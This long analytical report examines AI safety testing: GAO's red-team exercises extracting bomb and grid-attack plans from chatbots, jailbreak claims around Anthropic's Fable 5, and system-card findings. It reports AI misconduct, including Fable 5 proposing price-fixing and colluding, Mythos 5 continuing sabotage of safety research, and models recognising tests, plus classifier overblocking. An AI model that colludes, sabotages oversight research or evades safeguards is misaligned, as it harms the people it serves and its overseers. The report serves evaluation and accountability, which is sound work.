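According to *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary that draws on the full report, the investigators posed as ordinary people with limited knowledge of AI and used individual accounts. They started on free versions and later paid for three of the services to get higher usage limits. They would end a test when a chatbot had given potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without any. Unlike Cisco and SPLX, GAO therefore tested finished products, with whatever filters and monitoring the companies had in place.

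All four chatbots refused at first. Prompts that the investigators had prepared from government and academic sources failed on every one. The investigators then adapted their approach using common techniques, which GAO did not publish, and within 12 hours each chatbot had given them what they wanted. Two provided information about making and detonating a bomb, and two about attacking substations. All four suggested specific locations, and three suggested a time. (Even a short summary can go wrong: FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) has both grid plans using drones, while GAO's table lists drones for one and firearms for the other.)

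Some of the safeguards worked too late. Brinsa reports that one company suspended the covert account after the test had ended. Two other companies deleted parts of the chat history the next day, but GAO couldn't tell whether this was a safeguard or an error.

#### How GAO judged the plans

As Brinsa explains, GAO called the information viable if someone could probably carry out a plan based on it. That is a lower standard than showing that an attack would succeed. Investigators consulted a bomb squad commander and an official from an association of electric companies, visited suggested locations and checked whether they could obtain the materials. They built nothing, and GAO acknowledged that it could not verify every step.

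According to FedScoop, the experts confirmed that the explosives would detonate and that the grid attack would have an effect. *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) reports that the plans also contained mistakes. One plan put roads in the wrong place, and high walls at another site would have made the targets hard to see. An attacker could discover such errors by visiting the sites, as GAO did, so they are only modestly reassuring.

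The best part of the study is that GAO checked the answers with people who knew whether the information would work. Most red-team results depend on a judge, often another AI model, deciding whether an answer looks harmful.

It is less clear how much the chatbots added to what an attacker could already do. GAO says that the information wasn't new, and that the chatbots assembled it in hours instead of weeks or months. That estimate is plausible, but the study didn't measure the time saved. It had four tests, one per chatbot, and no comparison group using a search engine. GAO also cautions that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

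#### What the companies answered

All four companies told GAO that they had improved their products since the spring. Google pointed out that GAO had tested earlier models. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it worked to improve safety with each release. GAO tested only in the spring, so readers can't tell from its report whether the products have improved since then.

Anthropic accepted that a determined tester can get harmful content out of an AI system and said it took the finding seriously. It also said it could not verify GAO's findings, and it objected to the comparison between models. That objection is fair, because the chatbots faced two different scenarios and a single test of each can't establish which is safest. GAO's decision to hide the names at least keeps buyers from using the report to rank the models.

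OpenAI gave the most specific answer. According to Brinsa, it reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses and judged that three, or 0.9 percent, fell short of its current policy. GAO ran one exercise on ChatGPT and it succeeded, a rate of 100 percent. Both figures may be right, because OpenAI counted responses and GAO counted whole exercises. An attacker needs only a few bad answers and can combine them with many harmless ones. A company that monitored only the share of bad responses would conclude that its safeguards had worked very well.

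FedScoop reports that GAO official Kevin Walsh also described an unnamed company's account of the test results. The company said that of more than 300 prompts, a third had received harmless answers, a third had been refused, and a third had drawn suggestions of something less harmful. Walsh replied that GAO had still obtained the information it wanted.

#### What four tests can show

For each chatbot, GAO showed that in spring 2026 at least one tester without special access could get dangerous information from the finished product. But one test is not enough to estimate how often such an attempt would succeed. If attempts on a chatbot succeeded only 5 percent of the time, a single test would still have a 1 in 20 chance of success, so with 95 percent confidence we can rule out only rates below 5 percent.

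Treating the four chatbots as a sample from one population gives a stronger result. If the success rate were 47 percent, four successes in a row would happen about 5 percent of the time, so the average rate for exercises like these was probably at least 47 percent. This assumes that the four chatbots are alike and that GAO's investigators resemble the attackers a buyer is worried about. Investigators who can consult experts and work on the problem for hours may be better than most attackers.

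Hassan said that a terrorist could "walk away with a concrete playbook" in less than 12 hours. The tests support the claim that this was possible in the spring, but they don't show how likely a real attacker would be to succeed, or whether the same approach works on the versions now in use. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that GAO shared its findings with the companies on request, which should help them fix the specific weaknesses.

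GAO's report also covers a different risk from the one most business buyers face. A retailer choosing a customer-service bot cares more about leaked customer data than about bomb-making, and it would probably use the API with its own instructions and filters. GAO did not test for data leaks or test models set up that way.

### What testers gain from their results

A security firm gets press coverage and potential customers when it finds a new model easy to break, but has little to announce when it finds nothing. This can distort the public record even if every firm is honest. Suppose ten firms each test a model with their own 50 prompts, the true attack success rate is 40 percent, and the news covers only the highest result. That result would average about 51 percent by chance alone. Journalists add to the distortion when they report only the worst result from a test of several setups.

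Firms that developers hire have the opposite incentive, because a harsh public report may lose them the next contract or early access to a model. They also learn more about the systems they test, and auditors working inside a company can learn even more. Gray Swan has both incentives, since alarming results help it sell protection and good relations help it keep working with developers. These incentives don't necessarily cancel out, because it could be strict with one company's model and lenient with another's. Publishing the same benchmarks for every model makes such favouritism harder, but keeping test items private makes any favouritism harder to detect.

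GAO has no customers to win, but it was answering a question from a senator who wanted Congress to act and who now plans hearings. It also stopped each test at the first success, which suits a search for flaws but doesn't show how often the safeguards hold. GAO can't repeat months of work for every model release, whereas a commercial tester can use automated attacks to test each one.

For a buyer, an outside result is usually better evidence of a weakness than of safety. A hospital choosing a model for a patient chatbot could use Gray Swan's tracker to drop the weakest candidates, and a test like SPLX's to see how much a model's results depend on the system prompt. GAO's report is a reason not to rely on a model's refusals of an attacker's first few requests. None of these testers has attacked the hospital's own chatbot, with its records and tools, so the hospital would still have to arrange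 that test.

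## Claude Fable 5: the claim that no universal jailbreak had been found

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and cited outside tests as evidence that the public could safely use it. The model has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to vetted organisations because of its skill at hacking. The main difference is that Fable 5 has safety classifiers that catch requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry and pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anyone who got past the classifiers would have something close to Mythos 5.

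In the launch post, Anthropic wrote that a bug bounty had "produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing". A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of forbidden behaviour rather than one narrow answer. In the next sentence, Anthropic wrote that other outside testers had also failed to find one so far, but that the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had "made progress towards one within a brief initial testing window".

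Much of the press coverage left out one or both of these statements. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) mentions red-teaming but not the hours, the claim or the institute's progress. The headline of Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) overstates Anthropic's claim, since Fable 5 has those capabilities and only the safeguards stop people from using them. SC Media gave more detail than either, reporting that the bounty had drawn about 100,000 attempts and produced two narrower jailbreaks.

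After the US government forced the model offline on 12 June, Quartz (2026) reported that several testers, including the institute, had not found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, made the same claim about the same testers and warned that someone would probably find one eventually. Neither the article nor the statement mentioned that the institute had made partial progress towards one, although Anthropic had published that caveat three days earlier.

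### What "universal" leaves out

In the system card for Fable 5, Anthropic defines a universal jailbreak as one that unblocks most or all cyber tasks, while a task-specific jailbreak unblocks a single task. Anthropic worries more about universal jailbreaks because they let an attacker do large-scale harm without finding a new bypass each time. But a criminal who wants ransomware needs only a jailbreak that produces ransomware, and someone with twenty narrow jailbreaks may be almost as well equipped as someone with a universal one.

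Anthropic made the claim in the cybersecurity section of its launch post, so it doesn't cover help with biological weapons. It also doesn't cover prompt injection, which is the greater worry for most companies that let a model read their email.

Anthropic also limited its statement about the other outside testers to long tasks the model carries out as an agent. It focused on these tasks because they make widespread abuse possible. Within a few hours, however, the institute had a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to answer single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. About two days later, it had extended the jailbreak so that the model sometimes took several steps of an attack, though the institute could not reliably get it to complete a long task.

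Whether that counts as universal depends on the definition. In its 12 June statement, Anthropic described a universal jailbreak as one that unblocks "a wide range of cyber capabilities", which is looser than "most or all". At least for questions, a technique that works in several areas of hacking arguably meets the looser definition.

Readers of the launch post could easily have missed this weakness, because Anthropic reported there that an unnamed partner had sent Fable 5 single harmful requests, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and that the model had complied with none. Both results can be right, because the institute developed a new attack and the partner used old ones. A buyer who read only about the partner's test would think the model was safest against single requests, although those were where the institute first broke through.

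### Who was testing, and what they attacked

Anthropic and its outside testers used different targets and had different amounts of time.

| Tester | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, an estimated 1,000 hours | Two task-specific jailbreaks |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreaks |
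| UK AISI | Fable 5 with its final safeguards | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single questions, parts of longer attacks |
| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days adapting one attack, about five on another | One Firefox exploit, several simpler tasks |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5 percent of short tasks completed |

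The 1,000 hours in the launch claim came from attacks on Opus 4.8, not Fable 5. Anthropic explained this in the system card, but not in the launch post's sentence about the bounty. The two models used the same classifier but had separate probes, which are small detectors that read a model's internal activity and select the traffic the classifier should examine. Opus 4.8 was a reasonable stand-in, and Anthropic acknowledged that the two systems were not identical. Still, anyone who read that a bounty for a new product had lasted over 1,000 hours would assume that people had been attacking that product.

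The number of hours is also an estimate. Anthropic wrote in the card that it believed 100,000 attempts corresponded to "on the order of 1,000 hours", which became "over 1,000 hours" in the launch post. That is 36 seconds per attempt. If the private testers worked at the same pace, their 2,000 submissions against Fable 5 took 20 hours. They may well have worked more slowly, but the card doesn't include their hours.

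Bounty hunters also worked under restrictions that real attackers might not face. They could not run highly automated attacks, because they had no API access, and they could not return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. Anthropic listed both limits in the card and noted that identity checks and the short duration had reduced the number of attempts on Fable 5. Anthropic's own automated attacker could go back after a block. It completed 5 percent of the short tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57 percent on Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards, which is strong evidence that the new safeguards were an improvement.

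Other contractors had less success than Trajectory Labs, a testing company. 10a Labs tried for about 20 hours to get ransomware from the model and failed. ALICE found that the safeguards blocked borderline requests inconsistently but could not get the model to complete any of the set tasks.

### What 1,000 hours can show

If testers of a given skill find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate, then by the rule of three, 1,000 hours without a find rules out, with 95 percent confidence, rates higher than three per 1,000 hours, or one every 333 hours. Ten people working 40 hours a week would put in 333 hours in less than a week. So even if we accept the launch figure, it is compatible with a small full-time team finding a universal jailbreak within days. With 20 hours of testing, the rough estimate for the private bounty, the limit is about one every seven hours.

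Some hours of testing are also more productive than others. A thousand people who each try for an hour may all start with the same well-known tricks, whereas a team that works for two weeks can build on what it learns. The institute's specialists made more progress against Fable 5 in about two days than the private bounty's participants did in 2,000 submissions, although part of the specialists' work was easier because it included single questions, which the bounty did not. The institute warned against using its times to compare Fable 5 with other models, because it had little time and had to adapt its methods to long agentic tasks.

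A buyer could reasonably infer from the launch post that casual attackers would find it very hard to turn Fable 5 into a general hacking tool. But the buyer would have been wrong to infer that experts had spent 1,000 hours on Fable 5 itself, or that they had got nothing from it. Anthropic did not expect its classifiers to be perfect. It wrote in the card that it expected them to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts.

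Past results also suggested that the claim might not stay true for long. According to UKTN's *AI safeguards 'improving' but still 'vulnerable', report finds* (2025), the institute had found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested.

### The safety margin

Anthropic designed the classifiers so that many successful bypasses would do little harm. It divides cybersecurity requests into four groups: prohibited uses, such as ransomware; high-risk work that professionals also do, such as writing exploits; low-risk work that mostly helps defenders; and benign tasks, such as debugging. The classifiers are meant to block the first two groups, but they also block much of the third and some of the fourth. Anthropic calls this deliberate overblocking a safety margin.

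Suppose a classifier gives each request a risk score from 0 to 100, and truly dangerous requests score 70 or more. If the developer blocks everything from 70 up, an attacker who disguises a dangerous request well enough to lower its score by 20 points will often succeed. If the developer blocks everything from 40 up, a request whose score drops from 80 to 60 is still blocked. The same disguise would get a request through if its score dropped from 50 to 30, but that request wasn't very dangerous.

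The safety margin burdens honest users. Anthropic made it wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and estimated at launch that the safeguards would trigger in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. When they do, the customer gets an answer from Opus 4.8 and a notice about the switch. A security company that bought Fable 5 for its hacking skill would often get Opus 4.8's answers at twice the price of Opus 4.8.

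Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) also uses the margin to classify jailbreaks. It calls a jailbreak minor if it unlocks only requests in the margin, or sometimes ambiguous ones. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic wrote that all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by then were minor. This is hard to reconcile with the institute's results in Anthropic's system card, which include answers about exploiting software flaws and several steps of what the institute called malicious activity. Anthropic may have meant only jailbreaks reported after the launch.

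### From the launch to the suspension

Soon after the launch, a well-known jailbreaker who posts as Pliny the Liberator announced that he had "liberated" Fable 5. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that his screenshots appeared to show useful answers on cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. Anthropic replied that this was not a jailbreak of its safety systems. It said some of the answers had not come from Fable 5, and the rest was general information that was already public. According to Anthropic, Pliny had persuaded the model to continue after it refused but had not got past the separate classifiers. The company also reviewed recent use and found no sign that anyone had got past the safeguards to produce truly dangerous material.

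If the answers were as harmless as Anthropic said, they don't contradict the launch claim. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak has to give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. That definition suits a company trying to prevent catastrophes, but a school that offers the model to pupils would care about any answer on explosives, even one they could find in a library. And if Opus 4.8 wrote some of the answers after a block, the user still received them from a product sold as Fable 5.

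A more systematic test appeared on 15 June. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) describes hundreds of thousands of automated attacks based on 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. A panel of three AI judges checked each apparent success. Both models resisted most attacks, but the researchers found more remaining weakness than the overall figures suggested, mainly against attackers that adapted to the model's answers.

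By then customers could no longer use Fable 5. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order that applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It barred all foreign nationals from using either model, in the United States or abroad, including Anthropic's foreign employees, as The Decoder noted. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality immediately, so it shut off both models for everyone, three days after Fable 5 went on sale.

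### The Amazon report and the case for the order

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, an Anthropic partner that sells access to Anthropic's models. They had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and used it to get the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. The model also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic checked how much the technique would help an attacker and found that weaker models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested, even the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had not exposed any ability unique to Mythos-class models and had involved only routine defensive work.

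The comparison is good evidence that the answers in the report added little to what attackers already had. It is weaker evidence about the technique, because if the researchers tried it only on easy flaws, less capable models would match the results even if the technique also worked on hard ones. Anthropic ran the comparison itself, while it badly wanted the controls lifted.

Anthropic's description of the findings also changed. On 12 June, it said the demonstration had identified a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. It did not mention the exploit code until its account of 30 June. A few days later, Anthropic published a list of what the classifiers should stop. The list put exploit development in the high-risk group and said that Anthropic blocks the automatic generation of exploits. By that standard, the classifiers had let through something they were supposed to block, though this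 example was harmless.

According to Anthropic, the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and by the evening of 12 June officials had described the evidence only verbally. The government's reasons for acting have to be inferred partly from Anthropic's own documents. Mythos 5 produced a working exploit in 88.4 percent of attempts on a test using flaws in the Firefox browser, compared with 8.8 percent for Opus 4.8. Only the safeguards kept the public from using that ability. The British institute had gone from single answers to parts of real attacks in about two days and was working on changes that might let it complete them. An official who then learned of another bypass, from a different team, could reasonably have worried that it would lead to something more serious.

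Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It argued that this standard would stop every developer from releasing new models, because every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks. It supported letting the government block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent legal process based on technical facts. The order was also poorly matched to the danger, because it would have cut off foreign defenders while leaving American attackers with access. A temporary order to fix the flaw would have been more proportionate.

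### The new classifier and the return

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic worked with the government and Amazon and trained a new classifier to catch the behaviour in the report. It blocks that technique in over 99 percent of cases. Someone who could try a hundred times, with an independent 1 percent chance of success each time, would still have a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic says the few responses that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker. The new classifier also blocks more harmless coding and debugging requests than the old one did.

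Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing centre in the US Department of Commerce, examined both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic reports that they "agree that they are extraordinarily strong", but gives no scores or description of the tests. If its account is accurate, it supports Anthropic's complaint that the order was excessive, because CAISI's praise included the safeguards that Amazon's researchers had got past. However, safeguards that are extraordinarily strong by the industry's standards can still be too weak for a model this capable.

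On 26 June, the government allowed a group of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and the model returned for users worldwide on 1 July, though customers of Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services had to wait longer. For most buyers, the worst consequence was probably losing the model for almost three weeks, which they could not have predicted from any attack success rate.

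### Whether the launch claim was false

Nothing that happened in June disproved the claim. Pliny's answers and Amazon's findings were narrow, and Anthropic had predicted narrow jailbreaks. On 30 June, Anthropic wrote that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. The government could act without finding one, so the suspension doesn't prove that one existed.

However, the claim left out an important detail. Anthropic cited 1,000 hours of testing for Fable 5, but nearly all of the attempts had been on another model. It could have fixed this by adding a few words, such as "on Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards". It handled the institute's progress much better, disclosing it in the next sentence, although "progress towards one" is a mild description of a jailbreak that was already producing answers about hacking.

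Some readers also took "no universal jailbreak" to mean that the model was secure, a misreading that headlines like Bloomberg Government's encouraged. Anthropic isn't responsible for every headline, but its 12 June statement made the misreading more likely because by then the company had dropped the best evidence against its own position.

### Anthropic's scale for jailbreaks

In June, the two sides disagreed partly about how much a narrow jailbreak matters, and they had no agreed way to measure it. In early July, Anthropic published a draft scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

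An assessor scores a jailbreak on four criteria and adds up the scores to get a level.

| Criterion | Scores low if | Scores high if |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can do the same | It greatly speeds up the work of experts |
| Breadth | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skill and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
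| Discoverability | It takes months of specialist work, or the finder keeps it secret | It is already public |

Capability gain comes first. If it is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad or easy it may be.

One of Anthropic's examples uses Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software, disclosed in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model that month and used it to find the flaw before any other tool could, the capability gain would have been large, because the attacker would have had a way into a huge number of systems that nobody knew to protect. If someone jailbreaks a model today and it does the same thing, the gain is zero and the jailbreak is CJS-0, because every security scanner already detects Log4Shell.

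By this reasoning, Amazon's technique would also be CJS-0 judged only by the answers in the report, since eight other models could produce the exploit and several could find the flaws. If the technique also worked on flaws that only Mythos-class models can find, it would score higher. An assessor would therefore have to test it on harder targets before giving it a level.

A buyer would learn much more from severity levels than from "no universal jailbreak". That phrase applies equally whether testers found a technique that exploits one Firefox flaw or got nothing. With levels, Anthropic could have reported at launch how serious the institute's partial jailbreak and Trajectory Labs' Firefox exploit were. A government could also announce in advance which level would lead it to restrict a model, which would have been useful to everyone on 12 June.

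The draft still leaves most of the judgement to whoever does the scoring, and Anthropic has not required an outsider to do it. The scorer has to decide which existing tools to compare the jailbreak with, what counts as a separate task and how much an expert would gain. Anthropic may raise the calculated level, for example if there is no quick fix, but may never lower it. This stops a company from explaining away a bad total, but the company could still score itself leniently on the four scores that make up the total.

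A jailbreak's level can also change while the model stays the same. When a rival releases a more capable model with weak safeguards, jailbreaking Fable 5 provides less additional capability, so the level may fall. That makes sense for measuring the extra harm from one jailbreak, but it means a developer's record can improve because a competitor released a less safe model. The level can also rise suddenly when someone publishes a technique that a red team had kept secret. Buyers would therefore need to know when a jailbreak was rated.

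### Fable 5.1 and 5.2

Anthropic began using the new language when it released Fable 5.1 on 1 September. It wrote in the system card that it had found no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1, and that this was still true of Fable 5. It explained that such a jailbreak would be universal, easy to discover and easy to turn into an attack, on a model that gives attackers a lot of help.

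The September claim is weaker than the June one. If a team spent three months finding a universal jailbreak and told only Anthropic, that would contradict the June claim but might not contradict the September one, because the jailbreak would be neither easy to find nor public. Nothing in the card suggests that this happened, but buyers can't tell from the new wording whether anyone has found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 since June.

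Trajectory Labs tested Fable 5.1 itself, spending roughly 74 hours and sending more than 6,500 requests. It found no universal jailbreak and could not produce a complete working exploit with Fable 5.1 alone. It reported 11 possible breaks, but Anthropic reviewed them and decided that all 11 consisted of help that its policy allows. That may be right for each answer on its own, but GAO's tests showed how much an attacker can do by combining answers that look acceptable. On Anthropic's own automated test, Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5.

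The policy had also changed. Fable 5.1 may look for vulnerabilities in source code for any customer, though it still blocks searches in compiled programs, which attackers use more often. Some of what Amazon's researchers needed a bypass to do in June is therefore probably permitted in September. The change helps defenders, but it also means that jailbreak counts for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 would not measure the same thing.

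eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* and ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* both reported that Anthropic had not given the British institute access to the new model to test its safeguards before release. eWeek pointed out that the institute can still find problems later, but can no longer influence the safeguards before customers depend on them. The September claim that no serious jailbreak had been found is also less informative because the tester that had made the most progress in June did not take part.

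Anthropic now sells a newer version, Fable 5.2, which *Claude Fable 5.2* presents as the company's most capable model for technical work. The statement of 1 September covers Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5. A buyer of Fable 5.2 should ask Anthropic for the CJS level of the worst jailbreak found in that version and the names of the outside teams that looked for jailbreaks.

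## The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 system card: the summary and the findings beneath it

Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is 319 pages long, with a two-page executive summary. Many buyers who open the card will read only the summary. Even if every sentence in it is true, the summary can give a better impression of the models than the rest of the card supports.

The Centre for AI Security and Safety (CAISS), part of the Norwegian research institute Simula, published an analysis of the card in June 2026, while the US government's order kept both models offline. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* summarises the findings, and Simula's *CAISS reports* page lists the full study as *The Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 System card: A Detailed Analysis*. CAISS compared the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google to judge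 how much the companies disclosed and how much of it outsiders could verify, but it didn't test the models.

CAISS concluded that the new model was more likely than older ones to compromise safety research, less resistant to prompt injection, and worse at handling the risk of self-harm. Anthropic had reported all of this, but according to Simula it did so "quietly beneath a reassuring headline". CAISS considered this way of reporting the clearest sign that Anthropic had presented the model as better than the evidence showed.

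CAISS also credited Anthropic with disclosing more than OpenAI and Google about how its models compare with competitors', and about contamination, which happens when a model has seen a benchmark's answers in training. But it criticised Anthropic for no longer disclosing some details about contamination. CAISS could find the regressions only because Anthropic had published them.

### One model, two products

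Fable 5 is Mythos 5 with extra classifiers, so Anthropic had to decide which of the two to evaluate for each test. Anthropic labels its choice throughout the card, but a reader who looks up a single number can easily attribute it to the wrong product.

| Results in the card | What the testers used |
|---|---|
| Hacking ability | Mythos 5 with safeguards off |
| Harmful requests, suicide and self-harm | Both products, and Fable 5 also with the claude.ai system prompt |
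| Prompt injection and malicious use of agents | Mythos 5 |
| Main audit of the model's behaviour | Mythos 5 |
| Smaller audit of misuse | Fable 5 with safeguards, including answers from Opus 4.8 |
| Sabotage of safety research (UK AISI) | A pre-release checkpoint of Mythos 5 |
| Running a simulated vending business (Andon Labs) | Fable 5, with no switches to Opus 4.8 |

In the smaller audit, an automated investigator tried to get Fable 5 to help with misuse, and in over half of the transcripts the classifiers passed requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 appeared less susceptible to misuse than Opus 4.8. That conclusion is about a combination of two models and a filter, which is what someone using Claude's apps gets. In the API, the classifiers simply block the request, unless the developer has set up a fallback. (The share was far higher than Anthropic expected in ordinary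 use because the investigator was looking for misuse.)

Outside evaluators had to decide whether to count Opus 4.8's answers in Fable 5's scores. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing company Vals AI published two sets of scores, one that included those answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. On another benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 refused about 35 percent of the tasks. If a buyer finds two different published scores for Fable 5, the difference may therefore come from the scoring rules.

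The Andon Labs result does describe Fable 5 itself. The testers told the model to outperform its competitors in a simulated vending business and warned that only the most profitable agent would survive. Competing against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, Fable 5 was the only model to propose fixing prices. It colluded more than twice as often as Opus 4.8, even after accounting for the far greater number of emails it sent. A company that wants an agent to negotiate with suppliers would want to know this, but Anthropic doesn't mention it in the executive summary.

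Anthropic reported the next version more clearly. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) points out that Anthropic put Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in the same benchmark table. On Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line, Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic attributed the gap, in a footnote, to the cybersecurity safeguards.

### Results that outsiders cannot reproduce

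CAISS found that outsiders can't reproduce several of the card's strongest benchmark results. Some depend on Anthropic's own testing software or proprietary methods, and others require large computing budgets or settings that the public API doesn't offer.

The cybersecurity results show how this can happen even with a benchmark from outside the company. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in exploiting 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. Anthropic ran the test using software from the benchmark's creators, with all safeguards off, and reported that Mythos 5 reached an average of 10.75 out of 16 milestones, compared with 5.56 for Opus 4.8. When Anthropic applied Fable 5's safeguards, they flagged 407 of 410 runs, so a customer who repeated the test on Fable 5 would mostly be measuring the classifiers.

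Anthropic has a good reason not to give the public a version without safeguards, and buyers don't have to rely entirely on its word. UK AISI ran its own hacking tests on early checkpoints and found that Mythos 5 performed about as well as its predecessor, Mythos Preview, which only vetted partners could use. CAISS found similar practices across the industry. But a result that only the developer and a few chosen partners can check is weaker evidence than one any customer can repeat, and readers can't tell from the number alone which kind of result they are looking at.

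### Sabotage of safety research

According to Simula, UK AISI found Mythos 5 "about seven times more likely to compromise safety research tasks" than older versions. The institute had the model work as an AI research agent and looked for attempts to sabotage the research. Mythos 5 attempted sabotage 14 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for Mythos Preview and 1 percent each for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

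These figures come from a test in which the institute wrote a record of the agent already sabotaging the work, then let the model continue from there. When the model started without such a record, the institute saw no sabotage. Simula doesn't mention the record, so its readers would probably think Mythos 5 is seven times as likely to start sabotaging research unprompted.

The finding still matters because an agent can begin to do something wrong after misunderstanding its user, and a model that tends to carry on is more dangerous than one that stops. The institute called the increase noteworthy but was unsure what it meant for real use. It also warned that every model it tested could tell its evaluations from real work when asked, so the clean result without the record may partly reflect the model recognising a test. It tested a pre-release checkpoint of Mythos 5 against the released versions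 of the other models, so the difference could have shrunk or grown before launch.

None of this is in the executive summary, where Anthropic describes Mythos 5's behaviour as "roughly comparable to Opus 4.8" and slightly behind Mythos Preview. The list of key findings, about a hundred pages in, calls the model "somewhat more vulnerable" to this kind of test, and the 14 percent figure appears thirty pages after that. "Somewhat" understates a rate fourteen times that of Opus 4.8, although Anthropic was also describing its own tests. Simula's summary makes the finding sound worse than it is.

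Anthropic had taken an unusual step to check the fairness of this part of the card. It gave Mythos Preview access to many of its internal discussions and asked the model to look for misrepresentations or omissions in a draft. The model's review called the draft fair, and Anthropic thought the review itself was slightly too warm. But the review covered only the section on alignment, not the executive summary, so it couldn't reveal what was missing there. (The summary isn't always the kinder version. It gives the overall alignment risk as low, while the detailed assessment has "very low".)

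### Prompt injection

The card's prompt injection results are mixed, and the summary draws mostly on the better ones. The table gives attack success rates for all three models with extended thinking on.

| Test | Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark, after 100 attempts | 4.8% | 6.1% | 9.6% |
| Coding, per attempt, no added safeguards | 0.45% | 0.0% | 7.03% |
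| Computer use, per attempt, no added safeguards | 0.82% | 0.43% | 7.14% |
| Browser, per attempt, no added safeguards | 29.7% | 5.9% | 31.5% |
| Browser, per attempt, safeguards in use at launch | 6.5% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| Browser, per attempt, updated safeguards | 0% | 0% | 0.08% |

In the executive summary, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 scored between the two older models on coding and computer use, and that it had the best result yet on Gray Swan's benchmark. Both statements are correct, but Anthropic left out the browser test, the only one on which Mythos 5 did worse than both older models with the safeguards then in use.

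CAISS is right that resistance had declined compared with Mythos Preview, at least in coding and browsing. Computer use showed no real difference, with the attacker breaking 4 of 14 scenarios against Mythos 5 and 3 of 14 against Mythos Preview. But most buyers never had access to Mythos Preview. They were moving from Opus 4.8, and for a coding agent Fable 5 was probably a large improvement.

A company with a browser agent faced the opposite situation. Anthropic called Fable 5 its "most robust generally-available model" against prompt injection because it shares Mythos 5's underlying model. But with the launch safeguards, browser attacks succeeded 13 times as often against Mythos 5 as against Opus 4.8, and they broke 25 of 129 scenarios, compared with 5 for Opus 4.8. That gap is too large to attribute to chance. Anthropic had built updated safeguards that stopped every attack on Mythos 5 in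 the test, but when it published the card, it was still only planning to deploy them.

Anthropic ran all these tests on Mythos 5 because Fable 5's classifiers could have interfered with the measurement. It wrote that Fable 5 inherits the results and that the classifiers add a layer of protection. This is only partly true, because when the classifiers hand a task to Opus 4.8, the customer gets Opus 4.8's resistance to injection, which was much weaker in coding. paddo found evidence of this in the later card for Fable 5.1, where every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests happened while the fallback model was running.

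### Suicide and self-harm

Anthropic admitted in the executive summary that the model had got worse in some ways on suicide and self-harm. It added that updates to the claude.ai system prompt had "largely dealt with" these issues and those it had found in child safety. A buyer has to look at two kinds of test to understand that claim.

In single-message tests with no system prompt, Fable 5 gave a harmless answer to 99.34 percent of messages that might indicate a risk, so a buyer who read only this result would see no problem.

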